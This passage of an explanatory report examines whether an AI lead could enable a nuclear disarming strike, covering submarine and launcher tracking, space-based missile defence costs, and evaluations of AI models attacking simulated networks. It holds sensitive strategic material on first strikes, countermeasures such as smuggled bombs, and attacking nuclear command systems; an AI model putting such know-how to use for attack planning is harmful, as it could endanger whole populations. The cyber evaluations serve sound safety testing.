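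A ship that moved at 15 knots and detected every submarine within 50 kilometres would need about 55 hours to cover the original circle once. By then the submarine could be anywhere in an area more than ten times as large. Fifty such ships could cover the original circle in little more than an hour. This is why large numbers of cheap drones are attractive, though a small drone could not carry a ship's sonar.

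Bombing the whole circle is hardly practical. Pimpale puts the lethal radius of a one-megaton nuclear depth charge at 2.25 miles, so the attacker would need more than 3,700 charges, about as many warheads as the United States has in its military stockpile. One hour after the attacker loses contact, the circle covers only 79 square nautical miles, and seven or more charges might be enough. The attacker therefore has to stay in contact with every submarine or regain contact very shortly before the strike.

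### Tracking trucks by radar satellite

Mobile launchers are easier to follow than submarines. Synthetic aperture radar combines the echoes that a satellite collects along its path into an image as sharp as a much larger antenna would produce. It works at night and through cloud, and commercial satellites can now pick out moving trucks. At present, one of these satellites passes over a given region about every 30 minutes, according to Pimpale. Before the next pass, a launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour could reach any point in a circle of about 2,800 square kilometres. If a satellite passed every minute, the circle would shrink to about 3 square kilometres, but that would take roughly thirty times as many satellites. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a continuous-tracking constellation in 2028.

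Horowitz points out that locating a launcher once is not enough, because it will move while the attacker passes on its position and the missile flies. During a 10-minute missile flight, the launcher could travel 10 kilometres in any direction. If one warhead destroyed any launcher within 3 kilometres, the attacker would need at least eleven warheads per launcher, and nearly 180 if the last sighting was half an hour old at launch. Roads and mountains would reduce these numbers by limiting where the launcher could go. Continuous tracking would reduce them much further, provided the attacker could redirect its missiles in flight.

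The defender can respond cheaply at first. Metal mesh over a road blocks radar, like the mesh in a microwave oven's door. Optical satellites can see through mesh, so the defender would have to add cloth. A laser on a satellite might detect exhaust leaking from the covered road, and the defender would then need sealed, ventilated tunnels or electric trucks. Pimpale thinks mesh and decoys would take only months, but the later steps would be expensive. They would turn a cheap force that could hide almost anywhere into a fixed network of shelters, like the one the United States considered for its MX missile and abandoned in the 1980s. The attacker would know where the shelters were, but would still have to destroy all of them.

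### The case that AI would tip the balance

Radar satellites, lidar and underwater drones all exist today. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that physics does not rule out a disarming strike, and that states have lacked the means to carry one out only because of the cost. The paper compares what one side spends on a weapon with what the other must spend to defeat it. If a missile costs $1 million and stopping it costs $10 million, the missile's owner has the advantage. If AI cut the cost of stopping it to $100,000, the defender would have the advantage instead.

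Pimpale expects such savings by the mid-2030s from AI that need not be superintelligent. His evidence is that aerospace companies spend most of their money on intellectual work. At Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, two American launch companies, research and development accounts for 28 to 48 percent of spending, and administration and sales for another 21 or 22 percent. These figures support a smaller saving than he suggests. Even if AI did all of that work for free, 31 to 51 percent of the cost would remain, making a satellite two or three times cheaper. To make it ten times cheaper, the cost of building and launching it would also have to fall by about 70 to 80 percent.

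Pimpale replies that the price of the parts also includes a great deal of engineering work. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. Larger production runs would also spread the cost of design and testing over more units. Much cheaper satellites are therefore plausible, but Pimpale calls mass production the biggest uncertainty, because much of what manufacturers know about making things reliably is not written down for an AI to learn.

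Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient lead in AI could build the network to find submarines in two to four years. No single sensor would be enough, so satellites would search the oceans, drones would follow what they found, and software would combine the results. The attacker could wait for clear weather before using lidar, whereas the defender has to stay hidden every day. Part of the network could be secret. Pimpale suggests that the United States might use SpaceX's Starlink satellites as radar receivers if something else sent out the pulses, because they already cover most of the world and can receive weak signals. The attacker would not have to find every submarine if it could shoot down the few missiles that survived.

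*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), published by OpenAI, describes a more dramatic scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. The decade to 2040 would then bring a century of progress at today's pace. The US Navy plans to buy twelve Columbia-class missile submarines and keep them for decades. Before the last of them first went on patrol, sensing would already have reached the level once expected 50 years after that submarine's retirement.

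Pruet and his co-authors offer this as an illustration and don't predict when it might happen. It is a good argument that navies buy submarines too slowly for such a world, but a weaker one that the submarines would be found. If both sides had the AI, a century of research could also produce quieter hulls and better decoys. If only one side had it, the defender would have to rely on physical limits, some of which would remain, since magnetic signals would still fade with the cube of distance and clouds would still block lasers.

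### How likely is a perfect strike?

Even very reliable weapons may fail to destroy a whole arsenal. If each attack has a 99 percent chance of success, independent of the others, the chance of destroying all 100 targets in an arsenal is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent.

| Chance of destroying each target | All of 20 targets | All of 100 targets | All of 500 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
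| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | 95% |

An attacker may accept an imperfect strike, but even a small failure rate is dangerous against a large arsenal. A strike that destroyed 95 percent of 600 warheads would leave 30, enough to destroy many of the attacker's largest cities unless the attacker could intercept them. Warheads also survive in groups, so missing one fully loaded Delta IV submarine would leave 64 warheads. Winter-Levy told Rodriguez that a submarine could carry as many as 200.

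The attacks would not really be independent, though, and shared causes of failure make both a perfect strike and a complete failure more likely. In the extreme case, every failure comes from one flaw in the tracking software, which ruins the whole strike one time in a hundred. Each target still has a 99 percent chance of being destroyed, but the chance of destroying all 100 rises from 37 to 99 percent. The average number of surviving targets is one in both cases, but independent failures usually leave none or a handful, while the shared flaw creates a 1 percent chance that all 100 survive.

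They also limit what better weapons can achieve. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the enemy has discovered the plan and moved its forces, the strike cannot be more than 90 percent likely to succeed, however good the missiles are. The attacker can measure a missile's failure rate through repeated test firings, but it has no comparable way to measure how often the enemy secretly discovers its plans.

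### Plans that nobody can rehearse

Fearon's objection that nobody can test a disarming strike in advance is strongest here. To be 95 percent confident that a method fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, an engineer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, and no navy can run that many against Russian missile submarines. In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Fearon adds that automation would not remove the problem, because replacing people with machines adds hardware and software that could fail.

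The attacker can test its tracking by following submarines for years and checking its records against satellite pictures of them returning to port, much as the United States could in the 1980s. This would show how well tracking works in peacetime against crews who do not know they are being followed, but not how those crews would behave in a crisis or whether every weapon would arrive at the right moment. The limits on testing therefore reduce confidence in the strike more than confidence in the sensors.

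Deception could undermine the sensors too. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that even superhuman AI could not combine reports from different sensors into one picture, a problem called sensor fusion, well enough for a disarming strike. Fearon, who largely agrees, describes the argument as a result from theoretical computer science: some problems are too complex for any possible computer to solve, even a quantum one.

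Part of the difficulty is deciding which sensor reports describe the same object. If two sensors each detect 20 trucks, there are about 2.4 billion billion ways to pair their reports. Efficient methods can find the best pairing for two sensors, but nobody knows an efficient method that always works for three or more. Decoys make the problem worse by adding objects.

Tracking might still work, because a problem that is intractable in the worst case can have good approximate solutions in most real cases, particularly if the trucks are far apart and look different. Geist's stronger argument is that if a decoy has the same shape, heat and movements as a real launcher, no amount of computing can tell them apart, because the data contain no difference to find. The attacker would then have to strike them all. If China had nine decoys for each of its 28 DF-41 launchers, that would mean 280 targets.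 Good decoys are expensive, however, since each needs a vehicle and crew that behave like the real ones.

### What would a leader accept?

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who joined him in the interview, think these doubts would stop almost any leader. Lalwani says that a president who was told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty might not believe it, and might not act even if he did. The system would have to be right about every countermeasure as well as every location. Winter-Levy adds that acting on its advice would mean firing hundreds or perhaps thousands of nuclear weapons.

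Their argument is persuasive for an attack in peacetime, when the leader can choose to do nothing. In a crisis, doing nothing may also look dangerous. A leader might expect to suffer 30 nuclear explosions after striking first, but 600 if the enemy strikes first. Striking first would then minimise the expected number of explosions if the chance of an enemy attack exceeded 5 percent. Leaders would want that chance to be much higher before striking, because 30 explosions might already destroy most of what they were trying to protect. Still, they would not need to be certain that the strike would work.

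Fearon likewise thinks a planned attack unlikely and worries more about two states that each fear the other will strike first. But in a crisis, states also move mobile launchers out of their garrisons and send submarines to sea, which makes a first strike less likely to succeed. A strike would therefore have the best odds before a crisis, when a leader has the least reason to attack. Sensors that could still find those forces after they dispersed would be especially dangerous, because they would improve the odds when the temptation to strike was greatest.

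### Can a large lead outrun countermeasures?

The usual reply to these objections is that a state with much better AI could respond to each countermeasure before the other side finished building it. Winter-Levy accepts this is possible. He told Rodriguez that the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. If it does, even briefly, there could be what he calls windows of vulnerability.

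A rival would probably find it harder to protect its submarines in time than its mobile launchers. Pimpale thinks a new class of submarine would take five to seven years, even with advanced AI doing most of the design, while the network to find existing submarines would take two to four. Covering roads with mesh would take only months, so a rival that noticed radar satellites going up could probably protect its launchers before the constellation was complete.

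The rival could also respond with the submarines it already has. It could send more of them to sea, run them deeper and slower, or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal, where no enemy ship could reach them. Fearon also suggests hiding nuclear weapons on the seabed or in remote orbits. Some of these measures would be slow or dangerous, but the attacker has to find nearly all of the rival's weapons, so the rival only has to keep a few safe.

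Secrecy might give the attacker more time. Winter-Levy notes that other states would see new satellites and ocean sensors, but might not notice AI that made better use of intelligence the United States was already collecting. American agencies gather more satellite images and intercepted signals than their analysts can examine. A sudden improvement in software could reveal launchers or submarines whose owners still believed they were hidden. This is the most plausible way for a lead of less than several years to matter, because it requires no new satellites and gives the rival no reason to change its habits.

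A secret advantage would be useful for a surprise attack but not for coercion. To threaten a rival with disarmament, the first mover would have to convince it that its forces were no longer hidden, perhaps by telling the rival where its own submarines were. Pimpale thinks a state that saw no chance of surviving a nuclear war might give in without fighting. Such a state might equally cover its roads with mesh, send every submarine to sea and put its remaining missiles on hair-trigger alert.

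## A missile shield in space: Brilliant Pebbles and Golden Dome

A state that expected to destroy all but a few of its rival's missiles might strike anyway if it could shoot down the rest. The United States has worked on missile defence for more than 65 years and spent about $400 billion on it. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) found that no system has proved effective against a realistic attack by long-range missiles. Breaking Defense (2022) reported that the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency disputed an earlier version of the study.

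### The three phases of flight

A missile fired from North Korea would take about 40 minutes to reach Boston. In the boost phase, its engines burn for the first three to five minutes and lift it into space. In the midcourse phase, the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes. In the terminal phase, it falls through the atmosphere in less than a minute. Interceptors for the terminal phase must be very close to whatever they protect, so covering a whole country would take a great many sites.

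American defences rely on intercepting missiles in the midcourse phase. Alaska has 40 interceptors and California has 4, each carrying a device designed to ram a warhead. Pimpale puts their accuracy at 55 percent. If failures were independent, firing four interceptors at each warhead would stop it about 96 percent of the time, and the 44 interceptors would be enough for eleven warheads.

Decoys would undermine that calculation. Nothing slows a light object in a vacuum, so a balloon of metal-coated plastic follows the same path as a heavy warhead. An attacker can release many balloons and hide the warhead inside one. If the sensors identify the wrong object, the defender may fire all four interceptors at it. The attacker could also explode a nuclear weapon in space to disrupt radar. According to the American Physical Society, a one-megaton explosion at an altitude of 400 kilometres would create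 a cloud of charged gas more than 400 kilometres wide, and radars would have difficulty tracking anything in or behind it.

A missile in its boost phase has a bright exhaust plume and has not yet released its warheads or decoys, so a single hit can stop them all. But the boost phase is short. North Korea's liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 burns for 289 seconds, and its newer, solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 for only about 170. Interceptors on ships or drones off the Korean coast would have to chase the missile from behind, and the American Physical Society found that even fast ones could not catch a Hwasong-18 fired from the north of the country in time to save Boston. Russian and Chinese silos are much further from any coast, so only interceptors in orbit could reach their missiles during the boost phase.

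### Brilliant Pebbles

President Ronald Reagan started the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983, hoping to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", according to the Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century*. It produced Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for thousands of small satellites that would each carry one interceptor. Earlier designs needed separate satellites to spot missiles and direct the weapons, but each Pebble would have its own sensors. The first phase called for 4,600 of them. Their designer expected each to cost $1.1 million to $1.4 million in 1990, or about $3 million today.

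In 1990 the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller argued that Pebbles would be worth their cost against the SS-18, the largest Soviet missile, assuming that the interceptors would have about 600 seconds to reach it. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026) calculate that the SS-18 burns for only 245 to 264 seconds, based on data from a Russian space rocket built from the same stages. Near the end of the 600 seconds, the missile would already have released most of its ten warheads. The physicist Richard Garwin replied to Canavan and Teller at the time that the Soviet Union could build missiles that burned out in 100 seconds.

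The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, removing the threat that the Pebbles were meant to counter. The Clinton administration cancelled the programme in 1993, partly because of its cost. A 1972 treaty with Moscow was also an obstacle, because it allowed only limited defences against long-range missiles. The United States left that treaty in 2002.

### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to design a national missile defence, later named Golden Dome, with interceptors in orbit that could hit missiles in the boost phase. It is meant to stop ballistic, hypersonic and advanced cruise missiles, including those of Russia and China. Trump first put the price at $175 billion and expected the system to be "fully operational before the end of my term", which ends in January 2029, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion*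 (2026). The Pentagon later estimated the cost at about $185 billion over ten years.

In May 2026, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that Golden Dome would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The administration had published so little about its plans that the CBO had to cost its own design, so the two totals are not directly comparable. The CBO's design has three layers of interceptors on the ground or at sea and one in space. The space layer accounts for about 60 percent of the cost. It would have 7,800 interceptors but could engage only ten missiles at once, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. That is roughly $72 billion for each missile it could engage at once. Without the space layer, the system would cost $448 billion.

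The space layer may never be built. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, told Congress in April 2026 that space-based boost-phase interceptors would not go into production unless they were affordable (Defense One, 2026). In September, Lair and colleagues found that he was still unwilling to give details about the system or its parts, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the 2029 date is realistic.

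### Why one missile takes 1,600 interceptors

An interceptor in low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes, so it cannot stay over North Korea. At any moment most of the interceptors are too far away to help, and the defender has to buy many to keep a few within range.

The American Physical Society estimates that it would take at least 1,600 interceptors to be sure of having one in range of a single Hwasong-18. It assumes that satellites detect the launch after 30 seconds and work out the missile's course in another 15. An interceptor then fires automatically and must hit the missile no later than 165 seconds after launch, so it has at most 120 seconds to fly. It accelerates at ten times the force of gravity to 4 kilometres per second, which takes 41 seconds and covers 82 kilometres. In the remaining 79 seconds it covers another 317 kilometres, so it can reach about 400 in total.

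A circle of that radius has an area of about 500,000 square kilometres. The society assumes orbits tilted at 45 degrees to the equator, which pass over about 360 million square kilometres, or about 720 times that area. With 720 interceptors, an average of one would be in range, but sometimes there would be two or none. By the society's fuller calculation, keeping at least one in range at all times would take 1,600.

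This figure is a minimum because it assumes that every interceptor works and that North Korea uses no countermeasures, and it leaves Alaska and the northern parts of both coasts and the Midwest undefended. If people had 30 seconds to decide whether to fire, each interceptor's reach would shrink to about 280 kilometres, halving the area it could cover and raising the society's figure to 3,600.

Missiles launched together each need their own interceptor, so stopping ten takes about ten times as many interceptors in orbit as stopping one. Missiles launched more than about 200 seconds apart don't increase the number needed, because other interceptors will have moved into range by then. An attacker would therefore launch all its missiles at once.

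| Missiles launched together | Interceptors needed, firing automatically | Interceptors needed, with 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| 10 Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

The CBO's design needs only 7,800 interceptors to defend against ten missiles. Lair and colleagues infer that this is probably because it assumes the interceptors fire about 15 seconds after the missiles launch, which would leave no time for anyone to decide whether to fire.

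Lair and colleagues calculate that it would take about 27,000 interceptors to cover the 110 silos in China's densest missile field. Starlink, the largest satellite network, has about 10,500 satellites. Their figure comes to only about 250 interceptors per missile because their assumptions favour the defender more. They assume that the Chinese missiles burn for 190 seconds and that the interceptors can fire after 30 seconds and reach full speed instantly, and they count the average number in range. They put the initial cost at $118 billion. Satellites in such low orbits last about five years, so replacing a fifth of them each year would add $24 billion to the annual cost.

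Even this price is optimistic, because it is based on interceptors that cost $1.3 million each, the lowest figure Lair and colleagues found. On one of today's American interceptors, the part that rams the missile costs about $60 million. The price also covers only one interceptor per missile, with no spare if it misses.

### What superintelligence could and could not improve

Superintelligence might help midcourse defences tell warheads from decoys. Software could combine radar and infrared readings over many minutes to detect an object that tumbles or cools differently from the others. But Geist's argument about decoy trucks applies in space too, since a balloon with a warhead inside may look exactly like an empty one.

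Better guidance would help in the boost phase, when an interceptor must hit a dim missile body beside a blinding plume while the missile accelerates and perhaps swerves. The American Physical Society accepts that machine learning might also shorten the time needed to work out a missile's course, though nobody knows by how much. Even if interceptors could fire at the instant of launch, giving each 165 seconds of flight instead of 120, stopping one Hwasong-18 would still take roughly 750 of them, down from 1,600. A system that fired so quickly might also shoot down a peaceful space rocket.

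Faster interceptors could cover more of the Earth, but they need far more fuel. One that reaches 8 kilometres per second would weigh about 5.4 tonnes, compared with 0.7 tonnes for one that reaches 4. Lair and colleagues calculate that the faster type would cut the number needed against the Chinese silo field from 27,000 to 7,000 but raise the initial cost from $118 billion to $171 billion. A superintelligence might design lighter parts and better engines, but it could not keep a satellite in low orbit above one country or make a missile burn longer than its designers intended.

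### Would hardware ten times cheaper be enough?

Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would bring a constellation of about 100,000 space interceptors within a superpower's defence budget. But spending at the two launch companies he cites better supports a two- to threefold cut.

Launch costs would have to come down as well. At the price SpaceX charges commercial customers, putting a 715-kilogram interceptor into orbit costs about $3 million, more than twice what Lair and colleagues allow for building it. If AI made the hardware free, their total would fall by only 30 percent. Launch prices may well keep falling, since they have already dropped about twentyfold without superintelligence, and SpaceX's own costs may be as little as a fifth of what it charges. A tenfold cut in the total cost is therefore conceivable, but the American Physical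 Society notes that the Pentagon has never achieved savings like those of commercial space companies on a complete system.

Even if the first mover alone achieved the tenfold cost cut, it would still spend more than the attacker on each extra missile. On Lair and colleagues' assumptions, countering each extra Chinese missile would take about 250 more interceptors, which would cost $1.1 billion today. The American Physical Society estimates that an extra missile costs the attacker about $20 million. The defender would spend more than 50 times as much as the attacker now, and about five times as much after the cut. If the new missiles burned out in 100 seconds, each would require nearly 1,200 interceptors, and the defender would spend about 25 times as much even after the cut.

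The attacker must also pay for each missile's warhead and silo, so the true ratios would be somewhat lower. A first mover with an economy ten times the size of its rival's could afford to spend five times as much as the rival. But a tenfold saving on interceptors would not by itself make defence cheaper than attack.

### A shield after a first strike

This comparison assumes that the rival can add missiles as fast as the defender adds interceptors. After a disarming first strike, it could no longer do so. Suppose a shield stops 90 percent of incoming warheads. If China fired 600, 60 would get through. If an American first strike had already destroyed 95 percent of them, China would have only 30 left to fire, and 3 would get through. A shield that would be nearly useless against a full attack could therefore make a first strike look survivable to a leader willing to lose three cities. This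 is why Pimpale calls missile defence the part that makes the whole plan viable.

Choosing when to attack also helps the first mover defend itself, because it would know when to expect retaliation. It could then let its interceptors fire automatically for an hour or two, with less risk of hitting a harmless rocket.

However, the shield might face more surviving missiles at once than it could engage. One Russian Delta IV submarine carries 16 missiles with four warheads each, and in a 1991 exercise a Soviet submarine of this class fired all 16 in under four minutes. A shield that could engage ten missiles at once might let through six, carrying 24 warheads. The strike and the shield would also both have to work on the same day, without a rehearsal.

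A rival has reason to fear even a poor shield. The American Physical Society observes that a missile defence gives decisive protection only when it is almost perfect, but drives an arms race from the start. Orbits that pass over North Korea also pass over China, so interceptors meant for North Korean missiles would also threaten Chinese ones. The interceptors could also destroy satellites, perhaps including those that warn of a nuclear attack. A purely defensive constellation would therefore look to China much like preparation for a first strike.

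### Which countermeasures could be ready first?

Rivals already have weapons that could attack a shield in space. Russia and China have tested missiles that destroy satellites, and in 2019 Russia's defence minister said that at least five divisions of mobile missiles had lasers to dazzle satellites. A 1990 study by Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated that destroying undefended Pebbles with small ground-launched weapons would cost about one-fortieth as much as the Pebbles. The attacker would need to destroy only the interceptors within reach of its silos. It would then have to launch its missiles quickly, because other interceptors would arrive within minutes. A nuclear explosion in orbit would do wider and longer-lasting damage, though it would also harm the attacker's own satellites.

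Another cheap countermeasure is to launch rockets without warheads. They would draw interceptors away from the real missiles, and an automatic system would be especially easy to fool. Putting more warheads on existing missiles could also be fairly quick. It would strain midcourse defences but do little against an interceptor that hits the missile before it releases its warheads.

Faster-burning missiles would be very effective against the shield but would take longer to deploy. Garwin estimated that a missile would need to be only 5 percent heavier to burn out in 100 seconds. A burn that short would raise the number of interceptors needed against China's 110-silo field from 27,000 to about 130,000. But a state would have to design and test the new missile and then replace its old ones. The American Physical Society says that major weapons take a decade or more to develop and deploy.

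Some weapons avoid the shield altogether. A ship near the coast could fire an ordinary short-range missile. Russia is also developing Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that could carry a warhead to a coastal city. Poseidon would take much longer than a missile to cross an ocean, but retaliation does not have to be fast to deter an attack. The drones would, however, have to evade the undersea sensors that an attacker would build to hunt submarines.

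Smuggling bombs in with drug shipments, Fearon's example, requires no new delivery system, so a state with spare warheads could try it long before anyone finished a shield. This would be terribly risky, because the discovery of one bomb could start the war it was meant to deter, and the state's leaders would have to trust a few people abroad with a nuclear weapon. A government that expected to lose its deterrent might still take that risk.

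The American Physical Society thinks a space shield able to defend against North Korea would take a decade or more to design and build. Pimpale gives a state with a large enough lead in AI two to five years to acquire everything it needs for a disarming strike. Even if he is right, anti-satellite weapons, dummy rockets and smuggled bombs could be ready sooner, though new missiles might not be. A lead in AI also might not last even two years.

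Secrecy could give the first mover more time. Pimpale suggests that a state could disguise orbiting nuclear weapons as an unrelated project, such as a data centre in space. It might try to hide interceptors the same way, and a rival might not recognise them among more than 10,000 commercial satellites. But firing one at a rising missile would reveal what they were, and without such tests a leader would be relying on an untested weapon for the country's survival. The rival's countermeasures would be of little use if its government could not send the order to retaliate.

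## Claude Mythos Preview and cyberattack on nuclear command systems

Cyberattack could make even a short lead in AI matter, because it needs no new factories. AI's skill at cyberattack has also been measured. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave access only to selected organisations. For a short time those organisations had something like a first mover's lead in cybersecurity.

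### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had already built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attacker starts with access to the network and must steal data from a protected internal database. This takes 32 steps, such as exploring the network, stealing passwords and moving from one machine to the next. The steps fall into nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

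AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the model finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The later version also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial network that the April version had failed to solve.

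| Reported in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Runs completed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
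| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. A model that could solve The Last Ones 45 percent of the time would succeed three times or fewer in about a quarter of ten-attempt tests, and six times or more in another quarter. The difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview could therefore be partly luck.

The Last Ones was also an easy target. Nobody was defending the network, it lacked many ordinary security tools, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but could not say how it would perform against a well-defended one.

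Zero Energy, the simulated network in the December results, was a harder test. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and intended it to have no way in. The attacker had to take control of a fictional company's research network. AISI spent five months designing it, and a model solved the test the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

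The models had some help. A configuration error let them reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. AISI had also switched off a Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation. The network had automatic defences, but no security team to notice and respond to the attack. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, though he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

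OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every run it completed, whereas the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. This is the most important result for judging the value of a lead, because a state one generation of models ahead might be able to break into networks that its rival's AI could not enter.

AISI also measures progress by the length of the tasks, in hours of human expert work, that models can complete 80 percent of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a state with a one-year lead could automate tasks about six times as long as those its rival could. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend, but AISI cannot tell by how much because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more.

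### What defenders received first

In early April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. By June they had found more than 10,000 flaws, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026).

In October Anthropic replaced the programme with three levels of access, described in CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The first is for defensive work such as analysing malicious software. The second adds authorised test attacks. The third has the fewest restrictions and is for a small group of organisations that test systems such as power grids and flight controls. Anthropic and the US government vet these organisations together.

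OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more widely but restricted its cyber capabilities. In September 2026 Axios reported, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, that only a small group of testers would get full access to them. AISI tested both Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled. A government that controlled the developer could disable them too, so the results in the table are a better guide to what such a government could do. They do not show what an ordinary customer could do.

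The defenders' head start was short. Within a month of Mythos Preview's announcement, GPT-5.5 came close to matching it on The Last Ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Both models come from American companies, so this does not show how quickly another country could catch up. However, AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone with enough hardware can run, were less far behind in cyber skills than in 2025.

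Defenders have found flaws much faster than they have patched them. Anthropic's partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and its own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of them were serious or critical. Software makers had released just over 9,300 patches, equal to about 7 percent of the number of flaws, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. The partners' figures come from only 33 organisations, and Anthropic thinks the true number of flaws is at least five times as high.

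Anthropic's own tally looks worse. By November it had reported 37,966 findings, made 7,349 of them public and marked 217 as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). In about two months Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. Both this tally and the figure of 9,300 patches show a large backlog, but they count different things, and companies may repair their own software without reporting it publicly.

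Human labour limits how quickly software flaws can be fixed. In October Anthropic had more than 29,000 possible flaws and had checked only about 6,000 of them by hand. Many reports also turn out to be wrong or trivial. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* says that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, examined 34 reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability. Better AI could do more of the checking and write the repairs, but people would still have to install them.

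### A "significant but perishable" advantage

Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, argued in 2025 that the first state to use AI well in cyberspace would have an advantage that was "significant but perishable". That state could repair its own software before anyone attacked it, and could plant backdoors in a rival's systems and deter attacks by threatening to use them. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he said this would be true whether AI eventually favoured attackers or defenders. He was sceptical that superintelligence would arrive all at once, and thought states should start using the tools they already had.

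The Glasswing figures show that repairs take a long time, which supports Danzig's case for moving early but also means the first mover would find it hard to secure a whole country. A patch protects only the machines it is installed on, and hospitals, factories and ministries often delay because a faulty update could stop essential equipment. Publishing a patch can make that delay more dangerous, since attackers can study the patch to find the flaw. Haigh advised organisations to deal with flaws within hours, not days, but few large organisations can do that for all their systems.

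The two advantages that Danzig describes can also conflict. Rival countries run much of the same software, so a public patch that protects American computers also protects Chinese and Russian ones. A first mover that wants to keep using a flaw must keep it secret. It can repair its most important systems privately, but its businesses and citizens remain exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw.

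An attacker can lose access to a rival's systems if the rival finds the intruder, repairs the flaw or replaces the machine. If a hidden route into one system has a 90 percent chance of surviving each month, it has about a 28 percent chance of still working after a year. If an attack needs five such routes, and they survive or fail independently, the chance that all five still work after a year is about 0.2 percent. A first mover with much better AI could keep finding new routes, but each attempt would give the rival another chance to notice.

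This matters less for stealing secrets or disrupting an economy, since an intruder who loses one target can move to another. Someone attacking a nuclear deterrent has to get into particular systems and keep that access until the attack.

### From a president's order to a missile crew

In the United States, officers at military command centres use data from satellites and radars to brief the president on a suspected nuclear attack. Only the president can order a launch. A command centre sends the order as a short coded message by several routes, including cables, satellites and radio. Aircraft can pass it to submarines using very low radio frequencies, which penetrate a little way into seawater. The crews check the message against codes they already hold before they launch.

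An attacker could try to blind the sensors, isolate the president, block the launch order or disable the missiles. Disabling the missiles is probably the hardest. Goldstein and Salib (2025) write in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that nuclear weapons are not connected to networks and hackers cannot reach them directly. They think the systems that carry launch orders may be more vulnerable. Some of these systems are also very old, and the US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in one of them until 2019.

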